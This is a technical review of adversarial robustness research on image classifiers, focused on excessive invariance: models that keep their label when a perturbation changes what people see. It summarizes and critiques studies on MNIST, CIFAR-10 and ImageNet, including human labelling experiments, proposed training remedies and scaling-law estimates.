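One classifier can both miss changes that alter the true label and change its answer when the true label stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used Gilmer and colleagues' two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier estimates a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 coordinates, and it is right on nearly all random points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing the ignored coordinates, a change of about 0.7 for a typical point, and the classifier still answers "inner". An attacker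 can also move a point along the outer sphere, shifting length into the ignored coordinates until the classifier wrongly answers "inner".

Moving along the inner sphere never changes the classifier's prediction, so a test limited to sensitivity examples on that sphere would detect no problem.

### Agreement with people falls even at small radii

Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST models at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on altered digits that people had given new labels. Models trained at larger radii gave those new labels less often, but they had higher ordinary robust accuracy, which requires the original labels.

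| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Robustness training makes models excessively invariant even to changes larger than the training radius, where it adds little robustness. The model trained at 0.2 had almost no robust accuracy at 0.3, yet on digits altered by 0.3 or more, its predictions matched people's new labels less often than an undefended model's did. Tramèr and colleagues report that even models trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. They found the same downward trend on the ℓ0 images when they trained models to withstand ℓ1 changes of up to 15.

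The trade-off cannot explain the result at radii below 0.1. A change of that size leaves at least 80% of the contrast between a white stroke and a black background, so people's labels should rarely change. A model could keep the same answer within that radius and still match people's labels on larger changes.

The evidence at small radii is also weak, because the test used few altered digits and the undefended network's agreement with people differed between two versions of the study. The decline across the whole range of radii is more convincing than the initial drop.

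This decline is in the models' final labels, and their internal activity seems to behave differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Engstrom and colleagues, who found that robust models rarely give nearly identical logits to two images that people label differently. Jacobsen's group had easily made pairs of images that did this to ordinary networks. Engstrom's finding is compatible with the decline in the final labels, because a model's logits can change a lot without changing which one is largest, and the largest determines the label.

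### Why these models still score well on test data

A model can keep its answer constant around each training image, out to half the distance between the two closest training images with different labels, without contradicting any training label. That radius is about 0.36 on MNIST and 27/255 on CIFAR-10, based on the distances Yang and colleagues measured.

Changing each pixel by at most 0.3 can change the label people give some MNIST digits, and at 16/255 some CIFAR-10 photographs start to resemble another class. But the training set has no 3s that were altered into 8s and labelled "8", and neither does the test set, because it comes from the same source. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered digits, since its creators centred and straightened the digits and made them nearly black and white.

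Networks can ignore much of the relevant information without losing accuracy on such data. Jacobsen and colleagues report that networks in the task with two spheres learned to ignore up to 60% of the relevant dimensions and still classified almost perfectly.

The certified model provably keeps the right label for 87% of test digits at a radius of 0.4. Memorizing the training images would not help it with new ones, so MNIST digits must have some property that predicts their class and survives changes that alter what people read. Tramèr and colleagues call such a property an overly robust feature.

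### A worked model of an overly robust feature

Tramèr and colleagues construct a task in which each "image" is a list of d + 2 numbers. The class z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the numbers depend on it as follows:

- x₁ is z/2. The labelling oracle reads only the sign of this number.
- x₂ is +1 or −1, and equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.
- Each of the other d numbers is a random draw with mean z/√d and variance k, so it gives only a faint hint of the class.

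For images in general, k is large. If k is 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time and is practically useless. In the cleaned dataset used for training and testing, k is only 1 + α, where α is small. There, x₂ matches the class with probability of about 1 − α/2, which is 99% when α = 0.02.

Suppose a classifier uses only the sign of x₂. Since x₂ is always 1 away from zero, no change of up to 0.99 can reverse its sign, and the classifier has a robust accuracy of 99% at that radius. But an attacker can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, a change of 0.6, which changes the true label without changing the classifier's prediction.

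The table compares this classifier with one that uses x₁, as the oracle does. The last column gives the share of images for which each classifier agrees with the oracle on every altered version within 0.99 of the original.

| Classifier reads | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.4 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.99 | Always agrees with the oracle, radius 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
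| x₂ | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.99, the perfect classifier scores zero on the usual measure because it correctly changes its answer when the attacker changes the label. Adversarial training would therefore favour x₂. But at 0.4, x₁ is still the better choice, so this model explains excessive invariance only at radii above 1/2. The effect would appear at smaller radii only if x₁ were harder to learn than x₂. Tramèr and colleagues mention such a variant but do not analyse it.

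The table and the proof for x₂ both leave out the small share δ of the dataset's labels that are wrong. This makes little difference, because the x₂ classifier's robust accuracy is about 98% if δ is 1%.

Tramèr and colleagues also claim that the most accurate classifier for this dataset is too sensitive because it relies partly on the d faint hints, which tiny changes can reverse. This does not follow as written, because the labelling errors are random, so x₁ always indicates the likelier label and the other numbers add no information. The most accurate classifier therefore uses only x₁ and withstands every change below 1/2. The claim would be plausible if the errors were in x₁ itself. The result about x₂ holds in either case.

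### Does cleaning a dataset create such features?

The model assumes that cleaning a dataset strengthens the link between an image's class and properties that people ignore, for instance by removing unusual images. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 1/2 in an MNIST image. They presume that this count is a weak predictor of whether a handwritten digit is an 8 in general, but report that it is fairly predictive in MNIST. It is also robust, because changing a black or white pixel by 0.4 cannot move it past 1/2.

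The example supports the assumption but does not prove it, because the paper gives no figures for how well the count predicts an 8, in MNIST or in other handwriting, and does not show that trained models use the count.

The digit with every pixel rounded to black or white is a better candidate for x₂, because it is just as robust and predicts all ten classes. Cleaning would still matter, because rounding works this well only on images with few grey pixels. But the model would then rely on the digit's shape, which is hardly an accidental clue.

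### Data augmentation

Developers who know that x₂ is irrelevant can randomize it in the training images, so that only x₁ reliably predicts the label. This is a form of data augmentation, which adds copies of the training images with changes known to leave the labels the same.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models on MNIST digits that they rotated and shifted slightly before adding the worst perturbation they could find. Resisting both kinds of change became harder as the perturbation radius grew. These models agreed with people on the altered digits more often than models trained without the rotations and shifts, but at large radii they still did worse than an undefended model.

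The test may also overstate how well this method works. The program that made the altered digits rotated and shifted training images to find close matches, so the augmentation resembled the attack.

### Making a network use all the evidence

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance in networks without adversarial training to the ordinary training loss. In their invertible network, the loss depends only on the logits. Once the logits predict the class, the loss does not penalize the network for leaving more information about the class in its other outputs, which the classifier ignores. A second classifier, trained only on these ignored outputs, was more accurate than the logits.

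Their modified loss works as follows:

1. A second classifier learns to guess the class from the ignored numbers.
2. The network learns to predict the class from its logits while making the second classifier fail.
3. A further term encourages the ignored numbers to follow a simple distribution in which they are independent of one another.

An invertible network loses no information, so if the ignored numbers contain nothing about the class, the logits must contain all the information about it. After this training, replacing one digit's ignored numbers with another's changed the handwriting style but not the digit.

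To measure the benefit, Jacobsen and colleagues added artificial clues much like x₂ to MNIST. In one version, the position of a single pixel revealed the class. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture. At test time, they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random. The table shows the error rates.

| Clue | ResNet, ordinary loss | Invertible network, ordinary loss | Invertible network, modified loss |
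|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

With the same network, the modified loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. The paper's headline figure of 38 points comes from a comparison with the ResNet, so it includes the effect of changing the network. An error of 34.7% is still very high for MNIST, and the method requires an invertible network. Rauter and colleagues note that the paper does not report robustness to ordinary perturbations, so readers can't tell from it whether the modified loss improves the trade-off.

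### Training on relabelled digits

Rauter and colleagues took a more direct approach. They added their 500 human-labelled digits either after adversarial training or during it.

| Training | Accuracy on clean digits | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people on hand-edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
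| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once recovered more than half of the agreement lost to adversarial training, but lowered robust accuracy by about 10 points. Training on both has the highest combined score if invariance examples make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks a model faces. No method raised agreement above the ordinary network's 80%.

Some of the lost robust accuracy may come from attacks that changed the true label, but nobody labelled the attacked images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

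Results also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the network reached 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement, which Rauter and colleagues cite as an example of what early stopping could achieve. But choosing the stopping point after seeing the results makes the method look better than it would in practice. The experiment also used one small network and measured robust accuracy on only 100 attacked digits, so it is at most a promising start.

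### Letting the answer change at large radii

Addepalli and colleagues report that doubling the training radius on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 81.1% to 64.9%. With AWP, a stronger variant, it fell from 80.5% to 71.6%, and robust accuracy fell even against perturbations of size 16/255. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to contradictory training images, such as a frog that partly resembles a deer but keeps the label "frog".

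Their own method trains in the usual way up to 12/255. Beyond that, it alternates between two types of attack:

- One attack includes a penalty on LPIPS, the learned perceptual metric, so that the altered image should still look like the original. The network learns to keep its original prediction.
- The other has no such penalty. The network learns to match a mixture of its predictions on the original and on a version altered at least as strongly, so its answer can move partway towards another class.

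With a large network, this method and AWP had almost the same clean accuracy, about 85.3%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 58.0% with this method and 56.2% with AWP. At 16/255, under gradient-free attacks that tend to preserve the human label, it was 35.3% with this method and 30.9% with AWP. The gains were larger on high-contrast images, where the label is less likely to change.

In a test on a smaller network, removing the two departures from ordinary training lowered clean accuracy from 80.2% to 77.2% but raised robust accuracy under a strong gradient-based attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. This pattern is expected if the full method's predictions follow some genuine label changes, which the usual measure counts as errors, but a slightly less robust model would also produce it.

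This method labels the altered images with the network's own predictions instead of human judgments, on the grounds that images produced by strong attacks on a robust network tend to look like the class it predicts. But if the network already ignores a visible change, it will predict the original label, and further training will reinforce the mistake.

### A separate radius for each image

Since ε*(x) differs between images, a single radius will be too large for some and needlessly small for others. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) adjusts each image's radius during training. It reduces the radius if an attack at the current radius fools the network and increases it if the attack fails.

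On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. The table shows a larger shift on ImageNet, where the attacks targeted randomly chosen classes.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Radius set per image | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

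Balaji and colleagues found that many images with small radii looked ambiguous, and that a perturbation of 16/255 visibly changed their class. But their procedure sets each radius by whether attacks fool the network, which is a poor guide when the network is too invariant. In the worked model, attacks on the x₂ classifier fail until the radius reaches 1, so the procedure would keep raising the radius well past 1/2, where the true label can change.

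The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) questions whether overlapping classes are the problem, because the distances Yang and colleagues measured between images in the datasets exceed the usual radii. However, Balaji's group is concerned with images that the training set lacks. The distances are also not much help in choosing a radius. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training radius less than a fifth of the one based on class separation.

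Other results suggest that adjusting the radius mostly trades one kind of accuracy for another. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes larger and adaptive radii as such a trade, and reports only marginal gains in robustness from a slightly larger radius. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), MMA, another method that sets a radius for each image, did not beat standard adversarial training against strong attacks. The 2024 paper's method gives larger radii to images where the model is already robust, so it too relies on the model's behaviour.

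Work from 2026 still varies the perturbations without asking people about them. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the size of perturbations according to the shape of the model's loss, mainly to stop robustness from collapsing during fast training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the problem by arguing that a model should be free to change its internal representation of an image as a perturbation approaches the boundary between classes, provided the final label stays the same. A model trained this way might represent the image differently as a 3 turns into an 8, but within the radius it would still have to label it "3".

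## How much of the gap between robust models and people is real?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison labels 93.6% of test images correctly without an attack and 75.28% under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. The scores under attack come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, with a score of 73.71%, so the two top scores differ by less than two points. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list includes no models newer than 2024.

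The record for ImageNet at 4/255 is less clear. The 30 models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.7%. Swin-L, the best of four strong models that Reznik and colleagues used, scores 62.3% under AutoAttack and 79.7% without an attack. Better models may exist, and because these scores come from a sample of 1,000 images, the robust score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Wrong labels may also explain some of the 38 points between Swin-L's robust score and 100%, since Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of ImageNet's labels to be wrong.

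If people gave every altered image its original label, the whole gap between models' accuracy on those images and 100% would be due to model error. The main test of that assumption is on CIFAR-10.

### Would more computation be enough?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the model that scores 73.71%. They also estimated how far the same approach could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

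L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E as the floor. For artificial images that match real ones perfectly, the fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Existing image generators are slightly imperfect, which raises the floor to about 0.56.

A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. The table applies both fits.

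| Case | Loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Size and training set of the best model | 0.70 | 73% |
| Unlimited size and data, existing generators | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited size and data, perfect artificial images | 0.48 | 90% |

These accuracies come from an attack that takes less computation than AutoAttack and gives results about a percentage point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation they used for their best model.

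The plateau is an extrapolation, since none of the networks came close to a loss of 0.48. The conversion to accuracy must also fail at some point, because it gives more than 100% for any loss below 0.34. A different version of the formula puts the loss floor at 0.52, which converts to 87% accuracy. All the networks were WideResNets trained with the same recipe. The curve is good evidence that enlarging these networks will not solve the problem, but another training method could have a different floor. The paper's abstract goes further and calls perfect robustness impossible, but a curve fitted to one method cannot establish that.

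### What people saw in the missed images

The best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. It mislabels about 632 of these even without an attack, since its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68%.

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 altered images, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the altered images as a fourth rater.

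On average, the three people gave the original label to about 1,675 altered images, or 64%. GPT-4 did so for 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 images, the ones the model had got right. This gives the human figure:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. They classed the remaining 727 as invalid adversarial images, meaning that the original label no longer applied. In 39% of these (about 284), most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. The researchers call these images "deceptive" and describe them as clear depictions of the wrong class, such as a horse that looks like a dog after the attack. They call the other invalid images "ambiguous" because raters could not make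 out a clear object.

On a deceptive image, the network gives the same label as people. The usual benchmark counts this as an error, but the error-region definition does not. On an ambiguous image, the labelling oracle would probably return ⊥ ("no label"), so no class would be correct.

The invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. They are stronger evidence about ordinary benchmarks than the altered MNIST digits, because the researchers found them at the usual radius of 8/255, while the digits needed far larger changes. Bartoldson and colleagues also show a training image, altered by the weaker attack used in adversarial training, that could pass for either a horse or a dog.

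### The gap after rescoring

Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273. The network is right on 7,371 of these, which raises its score to 79.49%.

| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Network's successes plus the average person's answers on its failures | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Rescoring raises the network's score by about six points but doesn't narrow its gap with people, because people also failed on most of the removed images. On the 1,902 valid images that the network missed, the average person was right about 83% of the time.

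By this count, about 28% of the network's failures came from images that no longer showed their original class, and 72% were real mistakes. The split depends on the rule for validity. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement, so all three people would have to agree. Each person gave the original label to 1,675 images on average, so all three can have agreed on it for at most that many. At least 954 images, or 36% of the failures, would then count as having lost their original label. Under Bartoldson's rule, more raters would instead increase the number of valid images, because one confident person is enough to make an image valid.

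The raters also saw only the network's failures, so removing invalid images could only raise its score. Some perturbations of the other 7,371 images may change what people see without changing the network's answer. The benchmark would count these invariance adversarial examples as successes.

Other researchers cannot just delete the same 727 images from the test set, because AutoAttack builds its perturbations for a particular network. An image that became unrecognizable in this study might stay clear when the attack targets another network.

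### Is 90% the human limit?

The 90.46% figure is best understood as an upper bound on how robust these three people are at this radius. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is not people's accuracy under attack. The perturbations were designed to fool the network, and an attack designed for people would presumably fool them more often. The figure also generously assumes that people would label all of the other 7,371 images correctly. If they mislabelled 2% of those, it would fall to 89%.

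But the attack does not explain all of the missing 9.5 points. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the unaltered ones. They must have mislabelled 11% to 15% of the unaltered images, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points or a proportion. Mistakes at that rate would account for 3 to 4 of the missing points.

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and many are hard to recognize even before an attack. A larger photograph usually gives people more evidence about an object, so the same kind of attack might produce fewer invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues say the effect of invalid images on other benchmarks needs further study.

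The raters also belonged to the team that ran the study, and they knew that the images had been altered. Their web page was headed "Guess the perturbed image!" and displayed their accuracy and how often they agreed with the network. Someone who expects a trick might reject the obvious answer, while someone familiar with CIFAR-10 might recognize objects that most people would miss. Three raters are too few to tell how much either effect mattered. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

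Bartoldson and colleagues treat the similarity between human accuracy on the altered images and the 90% plateau as support for both figures, but it is weak support because the two measure different things. The plateau is an estimate of what one training method could achieve with unlimited resources, whereas human accuracy depends on which network the researchers attacked to produce the images. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment suggests that people would probably have labelled nearly all the altered images as accurately as the originals if the attack had targeted an ordinary network.

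A model could also score higher than the human figure. The benchmark counts the original label as correct even when people no longer choose it, so a CIFAR-10 model could in principle score well above 90% by continuing to give that label, as the certified MNIST model did. This contradicts Bartoldson and colleagues' argument that people and networks must both fail on invalid images, except by chance.

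### Evidence that robust training brings models closer to people

Robust accuracy covers only images close to photographs in the dataset. Researchers have used other kinds of images to test whether robust models group images the way people do.

In the study of colour, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. Jenelle Feather and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2023. To make a model metamer, they started from noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of the network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural image. If the network discarded the same information as people do, the result would look like the original image to people too.

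Metamers made from the later layers of ordinary networks were often unrecognizable to people. Those made from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognize, but still harder than natural images. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of the differences between what networks ignore and what people ignore. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust models rarely give nearly identical logits to images that people label differently.

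Reznik and colleagues cite another finding from Feather's group, that when people could recognize a model's metamers, other models usually could too. Much of what a network discards is therefore specific to that network.

Golan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with controversial stimuli, which are images built to make two models disagree. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network over an ordinary one. But when both networks were robust, people often could not recognize the images, so it was hard to say which network was closer to human judgment.

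### Controversial images that people can classify

Reznik and colleagues solved this problem by using an image generator, so that the pictures would contain object-like shapes. They built the images as follows:

1. Choose two of the four robust ImageNet networks and assign each a different class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. There were eight classes in total.
2. Have the generator produce a picture from a list of 130 numbers.
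3. Adjust the numbers over as many as 500 rounds, favouring pictures for which each network is confident in its own class.
4. Repeat the search from several starting points, and keep the three pictures on which the networks disagree most confidently.

The study used 1,008 images, three for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Ten people judged each image and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how well different predictors matched individual people's answers.

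| Predictor | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images built to make it disagree with another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same networks, on images built using the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on average | 67.3% |
| Another participant, on average | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | 85.0–86.8% |

One of the four networks in the first row could have scored far above the others. In a simulation where people's answers followed one network's predictions, with realistic variation, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers. All four networks scored far lower on people's actual answers.

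Human uncertainty does not explain the result. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the four networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, while the majority of other participants matched about 93%.

These four scores are still a harsh measure, because the images were found by searching for ones on which the networks would go wrong or disagree. Nobody searched for an individual participant's weak points in the same way. The comparison with the 17 further networks is fairer. These networks' agreement with people was about 55% of the way from chance (50%) to the level of agreement between two people (81.3%). They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

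Higher robust accuracy did not reliably go with better agreement across the 17 networks, though so few networks could easily hide a moderate relationship.

The study does not contradict the evidence from metamers. It included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training had brought the robust ones closer to people. The images were also deliberately unusual, and participants had to choose one of two classes even if they saw neither. Adversarial training at 4/255 controls a model's answers only close to the training photographs, and most of these images were probably far from any photograph.

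The result matters for anyone who wants to replace human labellers with a robust model. Such a model might agree with people on photographs and images very similar to them, but human labels are most needed for images that have changed enough to make the original label doubtful.

### Large visible changes

Some changes are far outside the usual radii, yet people still give the image the same label. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) overlaid photographs with coloured geometric patterns. At the strongest setting in their human test, the pattern was about half opaque, so it could change a pixel value by up to half its range, about 32 times the usual ImageNet radius.

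Six people labelled 25 images at each of four pattern strengths, with ten classes to choose from and no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength. Five models labelled images with the same patterns, and the accuracy of all but one often fell sharply even at the lowest strength. The researchers had trained that one on such patterns. In further tests, networks trained this way coped with new arrangements of shapes but not with new colours.

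Invalid images cannot explain these failures, because people could still see what the pictures showed. The gap was smaller for larger models, however. Across 36 models and six kinds of change, the attacks' success rate was about 13 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. The best model, DINOv2-G, was fooled 10.3% of the time on average.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping the original label after people can no longer recognize the object. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, created such images by reversing the usual attack. The attacker changes the pixels by more than a set ℓ2 length, choosing the changes to keep the model's answer correct. Five people labelled CIFAR-10 images altered this way, with the option to answer "cannot tell". They also labelled images with random noise of the same length.

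| ℓ2 length of change | Network | People, altered images | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% |

The network scored 100% by design, because Borji kept only images that it still labelled correctly. Such images were surprisingly easy to find. The attack succeeded almost every time, and the network was almost completely confident in its answers. The attack also worked every time on an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 45%. Evidently, a network can be robust within a small radius and still fail to detect that the object has disappeared.

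The human data are limited to between 12 and 23 judgments for each attack strength. They also show no clear difference between the attack and random noise, so people may have failed because the changes were so large. At the two largest sizes of change, people answered "cannot tell" about 80% of the time. Most of these images therefore have no label and do not count as invariance adversarial examples under Tramèr and colleagues' definition. They are still a problem for a system that should recognize when it has nothing to classify.

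Sometimes, though, a model has good grounds for an answer that people cannot give. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six ways, for example by rebuilding them from small tiles or bent vertical lines. In a laboratory, 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes, over 11,400 trials in total. The best of 58 models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and clearly did better on the other three. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion.

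The labels in this test come from the undistorted photographs, not from what people see after the distortion. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard network would do no better than chance. When people can only guess, the picture has no label by the standard of human judgment, but it can still contain information about the original. Training one model on these distortions raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the tiles.

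A model can match or exceed human scores without seeing as people do. Li and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of models and people overlapped, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images. The models scored between 0 and 0.4, about the same range as older, less accurate models in earlier work.
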